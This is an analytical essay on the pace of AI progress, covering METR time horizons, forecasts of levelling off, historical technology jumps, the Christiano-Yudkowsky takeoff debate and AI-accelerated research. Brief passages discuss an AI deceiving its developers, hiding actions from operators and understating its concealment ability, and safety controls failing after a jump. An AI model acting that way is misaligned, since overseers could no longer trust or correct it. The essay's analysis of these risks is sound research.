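A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Earlier models could do this when asked, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it well. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its answer passes a check, so it works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check. The next table gives capability estimates from Ho and colleagues.

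| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 1.81 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 2.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | No | 1.97 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 2.09 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 2.65 |

In September 2024, o1-mini was 0.35 units above the June model. Progress from GPT-4 to the June model averaged 0.17 units a year. At that rate, o1-mini came nearly two years early, after allowing for the three months between it and the June model. But GPT-4 may have been unusually good for its time, which would make the following year look slow. At the 0.35 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for the period before the break in their trend, o1-mini was about nine months early, and at their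 overall rate of 0.55 it was about five months early.

Progress was also faster afterwards, with capability rising by 0.54 units a year from o1-mini to GPT-5. Reasoning models therefore seem to have brought a modest jump followed by a steeper slope, as AlexNet may have done.

They can't be the whole explanation, because models without this training were also improving faster. From June 2024 to February 2025, these models improved by about 0.4 units a year, more than twice the earlier rate. The break that Ho and colleagues found also came five months before o1-preview. The benchmarks probably exaggerate the jump too, since many test mathematics and reasoning.

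Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning model, and the line was only slightly too low over the next year. Some people had expected much more from the new training. Greenblatt (2025) had considered an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

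### A forecast that progress would level off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fitted a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. Growth on such a curve speeds up until the inflection point, which they estimated at 6 June 2025, and then slows towards a ceiling.

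They also proposed a model with two components, in which a reasoning model's horizon is

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

where d is the release date, b the strength of the base model, r the strength of its reasoning, and the γs are constants. Both b and r follow S-shaped curves. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. In this account, base models were already slowing down when reasoning arrived and kept the total rising. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough takes over.

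Later results contradict the single S-shaped curve. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, here around June 2025. The best horizons then were about 100 minutes on the paper's tasks, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the same month the paper appeared, and the bottom of its confidence interval is above five hours.

The two-component forecast did better but was still too low. Extending METR's old seven-month doubling trend from the last model in the data gives a time horizon of about six hours for June 2026. Each component can at most double after its inflection point, so the forecast stays below 24 hours even on generous assumptions. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a work week. METR changed its tasks in between, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but new tasks had previously changed estimates by less than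 60%. According to Faisal, the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026.

The statistical case for the S-curve is weaker than its low error suggests. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to minimise that error, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes also depend mostly on the few newest models. METR points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

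Ge and colleagues did not make a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their more general idea, that separate breakthroughs can add up to what looks like an exponential, is still possible. But the simplified version for which they prove a theorem doesn't match the record well. It multiplies several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, and its percentage growth rate falls each time one levels off, whereas the growth rate in METR's data rises.

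### Did any model in 2026 stand well above the trend?

Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, which at first looked like a jump. At the 131-day doubling time, the estimate put Opus 4.6 about two and a half months ahead of the trend, but the confidence interval runs from two and a half months behind to 13 months ahead. METR had few tasks long enough to test it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people had completed timed runs on just five of those, so the other 26 had estimated times.

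The argument that Claude Mythos Preview was a jump is based on Epoch's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post, calculates that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 equals about 2.9 doublings of the time horizon, although only two months separated the models. At the post's three-month doubling time, that puts Mythos Preview more than six months ahead of the trend. The post predicted that its time horizon would be 87 hours.

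METR could not test that prediction, because its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The later estimate of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra suggests that 87 hours was too high for Mythos Preview, unless Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch's index may still be real, because converting index scores into hours may not work for models this strong.

The next Mythos model did not add another clear jump. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its ability, but METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) found a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but did not estimate the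 step's size in months.

None of these leads comes near ten years of progress, AI Impacts' standard for a substantial jump, but that standard makes little sense when the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, so a model would have to handle tasks a billion times longer to meet it.

A steeper slope explains most of the gain since late 2025. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon would have grown to about 19 hours in a year. The actual horizon is roughly 40 hours, seven months ahead of that trend. It also matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 hours. But extrapolating from GPT-5 at the faster pace found by Ho and colleagues, 0.55 capability units a year, would have given a close forecast of about 38 hours by early November 2026.

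### A second acceleration inside Anthropic?

The strongest evidence that progress has sped up again comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes data on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier rate was already faster than the rate before the 2024 break.

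Much of this is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The remaining measurement is an internal version of Epoch's index (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR thought the faster pace had lasted probably mainly because of AI's own contribution to research, but Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for thinking so.

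In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper than before, also fits the published points well. In its report, METR argues against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a steeper slope. There are too few models after the break to tell how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

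The public time horizon shows no such second acceleration. If its growth rate had doubled in late 2025, the doubling time would have fallen to about two months, and the horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to well over 150 hours within a year. It grew to about a work week, which fits the 3.6-month doubling time. Perhaps Anthropic sped up more than the rest of the industry, or its newest models had not yet entered the public figures. The two measures also use different tasks, so they need not agree.

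### Unreleased models and release dates

The public record dates a model by its release, although its developer had it earlier. A constant delay would shift the curve without changing its shape, but changing delays can create apparent jumps. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model with a two-hour horizon in January and one with an eight-hour horizon in September, so its horizon doubles every four months. If it releases the first in May and the second immediately, the public sees two doublings in four months, and the second model appears four months ahead of the trend. If it releases the first immediately and holds the second until the following January, the same progress looks like a slowdown.

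Testing adds delays and gaps. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones. In 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 for some time after their release. Its observations about Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September but were published on 9 November. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest horizon grows by about a third in that time. When leads are only a few months long, delays like this can easily create an apparent lead or hide a real one.

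### Tasks without a checkable answer

Both measures rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the easiest to train on. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

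Results from ordinary work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them met the standard expected of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is too short to establish a trend, and the extrapolations convert Epoch's index into hours, which may not work for the newest models. But if the slower growth continues, the acceleration since 2024 will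 turn out to be partly specific to work that is easy to check.

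## Do past switches give reason to expect sudden gains in future AI?

Only a few AI fields have switched from engineered to learned methods, so people who forecast AI also look for sudden gains in the wider history of technology. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. They use the term "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from about that level to far beyond it, and their estimates of its length range from hours to years.

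### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts found ten events that clearly put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend, and 53 others whose jumps were smaller or less certain. The ten are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, Germany's Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The survey included two AI trends, errors on ImageNet and the strength of chess programs, and neither had a jump of ten years or more.

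Four of the ten events sped up travel or messages across the Atlantic, where a new machine doesn't count until it passes a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been about six years ahead of ships. But no plane flew the 1,600 miles or so without stopping until 1919, and that one was about four times as fast as the liners. Planes had become faster gradually, but the record for crossings didn't include them until one could cross, just as a record curve leaves out a method that is still behind. The missile is a more extreme case. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, and the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than aircraft.

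Nuclear weapons and the superconductor came from new physics. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were extreme on measures that few people were trying to improve. The ship apparently never filled its holds, and the gun's designers gave up accuracy and destructive power for range.

Jumps also tended to come with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Such changes occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one coincided with a jump. A jump is therefore a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, as happened on ImageNet after 2012.

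### How common are jumps?

In the AI Impacts survey, 12 of the 38 trends had clear jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The survey doesn't show how common jumps are in technology as a whole, because AI Impacts went looking for them and offered a bounty for suggestions.

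Applied to AI, that rate gives any one chosen measure a 1% chance of such a jump in the next decade. Someone who follows 100 independent measures over that time has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. The chance that a particular level of ability will arrive in a jump depends instead on the share of all progress that comes in jumps, which averaged 14% in the survey.

The share is much higher than the yearly rate because a single jump can equal many years of ordinary progress. Suppose a measure rises by one unit a year for 100 years and also jumps once by 25 units. The jump happens in only one of the 100 years but accounts for 25 of the 125 units, so a level picked at random has a 20% chance of falling inside it. AGI is a level of ability, so 14% is the more relevant figure, although it is probably too high because of how the trends were chosen.

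The kind of measure also makes a big difference. AI Impacts separates features, which are desirable but not the main goal of the work, from performance measures, which come close to that goal. The next table counts all jumps of at least ten years, including the less certain ones.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Share with a jump | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of ships | 16 | 81% | 4.6 |
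| Technical feature | Brightness of lamps | 8 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Product performance | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 33% | 0.3 |
| Other | Deaths from syphilis | 8 | 13% | 0.6 |

Whether a technology made a sudden jump can depend on the exact measure. The first transatlantic telegraph was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but showed no clear gain in energy per dollar.

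A benchmark that many laboratories compete on is closer to a performance measure, so the table suggests that its scores should jump less often than most. But this inference rests on only six trends, and the same reasoning is less reassuring for abilities that nobody is trying to improve. An AI system's skill at deceiving its developers would be a by-product of other progress, and jumps seem to be most common in by-products.

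### The case for gradual progress

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the best-known argument that AGI will arrive gradually. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse AGI would change the world almost as much as a full one, so by the time the full version arrives, its predecessors will already have transformed the economy.

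Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be extremely fast, since doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, several times the recent rate of 3% to 4%.

In September 2021 Christiano debated the essay with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt takeoff. MIRI (2021), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange that November. In the debate, Christiano added that if a cheap project could produce something hugely valuable, somebody has probably tried it already, unless hardly anyone has worked on the problem. He concluded that jumps should be more likely in fields with few people and little money, and rarer as a field grows.

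The board game Go became their main test case. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Christiano estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so AlphaGo Zero was about 11 years ahead of the trend. At least two of those 11 years came from using more computing power during play, and ratings from games between versions of one program tend to be inflated. Christiano raised his estimate from about five years to ten.

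Ten years would count as a substantial jump, and it happened in one of AI's most famous contests. Christiano attributed it to a shift from individual programmers and small groups to a large laboratory. AlphaFold 2 also fits this explanation, since DeepMind's full-time team was competing mostly with university groups. The largest AI companies already spend enormous sums on general-purpose models, so a newcomer would find it much harder to outspend them. Christiano accepted that the argument would weaken if spending jumped, for example if a field that had spent $100 billion in its whole history spent $1 trillion in one year.

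Yudkowsky answered that major advances often happen near the areas that attract the most money, but not in them. The Wright brothers' budget was a tiny part of spending on transport. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no comparable team was building a Go program with as much hardware as DeepMind. This is a serious problem for Christiano's theory, because whether a field is crowded depends on how widely one defines it. In 2015, for example, software as a whole was crowded but Go was not. Anyone who chooses the definition after seeing the result can make any jump fit the theory, so it is only useful for forecasting if its supporters name the crowded fields in advance.

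### AI Impacts on a jump at human level

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* goes through eleven arguments that AGI is especially likely to bring a jump. AI Impacts found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. It answers several by arguing that if the proposed mechanism caused jumps, it should have caused them in other technologies too.

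One argument for expecting sudden gains is that a developer could copy the first AGI onto many machines at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. Copying makes an existing jump bigger but doesn't create one. For example, a new audio player can spread to millions of computers, yet on each one it replaces a player that was slightly worse.

People have discovered many simple things before, and jumps have still been rare. This weakens another argument for sudden gains, which is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea and finding it would bring most of the gain in a single step.

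Another argument is that a technology's performance may jump if it becomes much more useful past some threshold. Suppose existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun becomes a hundred times more valuable once its bullets exceed 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Bullet speed would jump, but the gun would also cost much more, so value for money might hardly change. AI Impacts describes this argument as theoretical, with little evidence for it apart from the case of nuclear weapons.

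The group's answer about uneven skills is weaker than it first appears. To replace a human driver, a car must be good enough at everything, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replied that one kind of system often replaces another, so if large jumps are rare, this mechanism can't cause many of them. It said it would reconsider if it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere. The completed survey contains two good candidates among its ten largest cases. The aeroplane was already fast enough to beat ships but lacked the range, and the missile also had the speed before it had the range. An AI system that already works much faster than people and lacks only reliability would be in a similar position.

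The group's low estimate of how common jumps are is also out of date. When it wrote the assessment, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. The finished survey lists 63 events, though many are uncertain. The group also said it would raise its estimate for AGI if it found a substantial jump in recent AI progress on a measure that people had already been working to improve. AlphaFold 2 arguably meets that condition, at least when measured against the long-run trends.

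### Yudkowsky's case for abrupt change

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have precursors, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 95%, or even 10%, of the effect. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but don't build nuclear reactors. If a small change in design produced so many abilities at once in human evolution, something similar could happen in AI.

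Christiano and AI Impacts both reply that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science. AI developers do try to make each system useful, they argue, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be much more useful than a real one. Yudkowsky answers that the change that produced humans was possible whatever evolution was selecting for. He is right that humans prove such changes exist, but one case doesn't show how common they are, or whether developers would find one before slower methods had produced most of the same gains.

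His second example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes an average of k others to split. After n generations, the reaction is kⁿ times its starting size. Over 10,000 generations, it shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. A small, smooth increase in k can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that explodes. AI that improves AI could behave the same way if each improvement began to cause slightly more than one further improvement.

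But growth just above the threshold starts slowly. At k = 1.001, the reaction needs 693 generations to double, compared with 70 at k = 1.01 and about seven at k = 1.1. Christiano argued similarly that before anybody builds an AI that can improve itself to an extreme level in two hours, somebody will build one that needs two years. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but not about the gap between them. Christiano guessed that the time needed halves every year or so. At that rate, getting from two years to two hours takes 13 halvings, or about 13 years, and the slower system would have finished long before then. If the time needed instead falls from two years to two hours within a few months, the fast system finishes first. Nobody has measured this rate, which matters more to the argument than whether the curve is smooth.

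Yudkowsky also argues that gradual improvement in an ability can abruptly change how a system behaves. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it. An AI that could hide everything might act very differently. Christiano's economic argument doesn't really apply here, since no customer is paying for better concealment. Testers could in principle track concealment as it improves, just as they can score the separate steps of a long task, but a system has a motive to understate this skill in particular.

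They also disagreed about whether there would be economic warning signs. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI's effect on world output small until very late. He noted that designing a vaccine can take a day, but getting permission to sell it takes much longer. Christiano pointed to factories, chips, solar panels and data centres, where AI could raise output without waiting for many permits.

It is hard to tell from the years since the debate which of them was right. Yudkowsky observed that both of them would forecast the near future by extending existing trends, and that his own view allows progress to look normal until shortly before the end. Christiano objected that a theory which makes no different predictions in advance shouldn't get credit for AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2 afterwards. That is fair, but because the two views make similar near-term predictions, smooth progress since 2021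 is also only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Which past cases resemble a future change of method?

The closest precedents are the six switches to learned methods in vision, speech, translation, protein structure, global weather and hurricane tracks. Only the protein structure switch clearly brought a jump worth ten or more years of progress over the best prior system, at least when measured against the long-run trend. The hurricane track switch was borderline.

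With one jump in six past switches, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance that the next switch will bring a jump. The rule is a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (1 + 1) / (6 + 2). If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 58%. People remember most of these switches because of a startling result, so the true rate for changes of method is probably lower than this sample suggests. The calculation also assumes that the next switch will resemble these six, which is the main point in dispute.

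Some forecasters think AI has had no similar switch for a decade. They regard neural translation as the last great example of a very different method quickly beating complicated hand-designed systems. They think progress since then has come from many small improvements and gradual shifts, and they expect another such switch eventually.

Researchers developed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in steps, though it looks like a sudden break when compared with the simplest neural networks. When it appeared in 2017, researchers had already used attention in translation for three years, and older recurrent networks also improved predictably as they grew. The best language-model scores show no clear jump when transformers arrived, and their rate of improvement changed by less than a factor of two.

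Small improvements can also add up to a large one. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate innovations, an average speed-up of about 14% each. When progress has this many sources, one more good idea rarely puts a system years ahead.

Others reply that important technologies often come from outside the leading approach. The car did not come from improving the horse, and AGI may come from a line of research that is now unpopular. This is a good argument against assuming that AGI will be a larger version of today's models, but it gives little reason to expect sudden jumps. Cars in 1910 were only slightly better than horses. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one, and people adopt it once it is slightly better. Neural translation and learned weather models both followed this pattern.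 The exceptions come when a team improves its method in private and shows it only once it is far ahead, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2.

A 2025 essay, *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, argues that a much more powerful kind of AI could exist that nobody has found yet. The essay concedes that when huge profits are available, sudden breakthroughs rarely bring massive new abilities that people could have had years earlier. Its counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but they are weak precedents for AI, which many well-funded teams are trying to improve, because few engineers were looking for a better suitcase.

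Another event of 2025 shows how easily an outsider can mistake a gradual gain for a leap. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that this ability was not new. Two months earlier, Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad, and older models had seemed close to doing so.

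### When AI does the research

Past switches are least useful as a guide if AI systems begin to do much of the research themselves. AlexNet did not help to design its successors. Microsoft's speech network corrected its own training targets, and Edinburgh's translation systems produced extra training text, but each method brought a limited gain, and people still had to find the next improvement.

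AI Impacts similarly argues that feedback loops in which progress speeds up further progress are common but rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. It adds that such a loop would not strictly be a jump, since each step would be only a little faster than the last.

A process without any jumps can still overtake every forecast based on the old trend. In the 2021 debate, Christiano sketched a case in which AI's output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

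12 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months

Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take just under a year instead of ten years at the old pace. Output would end up nine years ahead of trend, even though no single step was a surprise. In practice, something would slow the process, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take.

Less extreme models also predict a fast takeoff. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. According to a comment on *Why I take short timelines seriously*, people who expect a "slow" or "continuous" takeoff often mean one to three years between roughly human-level AI and something vastly more capable.

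There is some evidence for this concern, because METR thinks AI's own contribution to research is probably the main reason for the lasting speed-up at Anthropic. A doubling of speed is far from an explosion, but the earlier switches could not have shown this kind of change, because people did nearly all of the research in those fields.

### How much warning would there be?

The earlier switches gave anyone who looked beyond the records between a few months and about two years of warning.

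A similar amount of warning would be less useful now. At the pace of late 2026, METR's time horizon grows tenfold in a year. A government that takes a year to respond to a warning would face systems that can handle tasks ten times as long as the systems that prompted the warning could.

If progress is gradual, developers can test safety methods on weaker systems before stronger ones arrive, and the public can see harms while they are still small. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents an argument that time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because that is when people have advanced systems to study. Anyone who accepts this might prefer AGI to arrive sooner if it also arrives more gradually. But the argument depends on the takeoff being slower, and a feedback loop in AI research could speed it up enough to eliminate the extra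 time.

Yudkowsky doubts that people would use the time well even if they had it. He cites COVID, which spread in fairly predictable waves while governments kept to slow procedures and failed to build enough vaccine factories. If Christiano is right, people would have more chances to react, but they might not use them.

After a jump, developers would be relying on methods they had tested only on weaker systems, and *takes on takeoff* warns that techniques that kept AI under control before the jump may stop working. The post distinguishes jumps in which a breakthrough changes how the system works from those in which its behaviour changes a lot but its internal structure stays much the same. A safety method based on that structure might still work after the second kind. AI Impacts adds that a large jump could put one company or country far ahead of all others and make a single decision to release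 a system matter enormously.

Some preparation is useful only if it is finished before the first clear sign of sudden gains. Examples are securing a model against theft, agreeing on who may stop a training run, and testing whether a system behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is monitoring it. Even Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff is high enough to justify doing this work early. Delay does less harm to decisions that depend on what the systems turn out to be like, such as detailed rules for particular uses.
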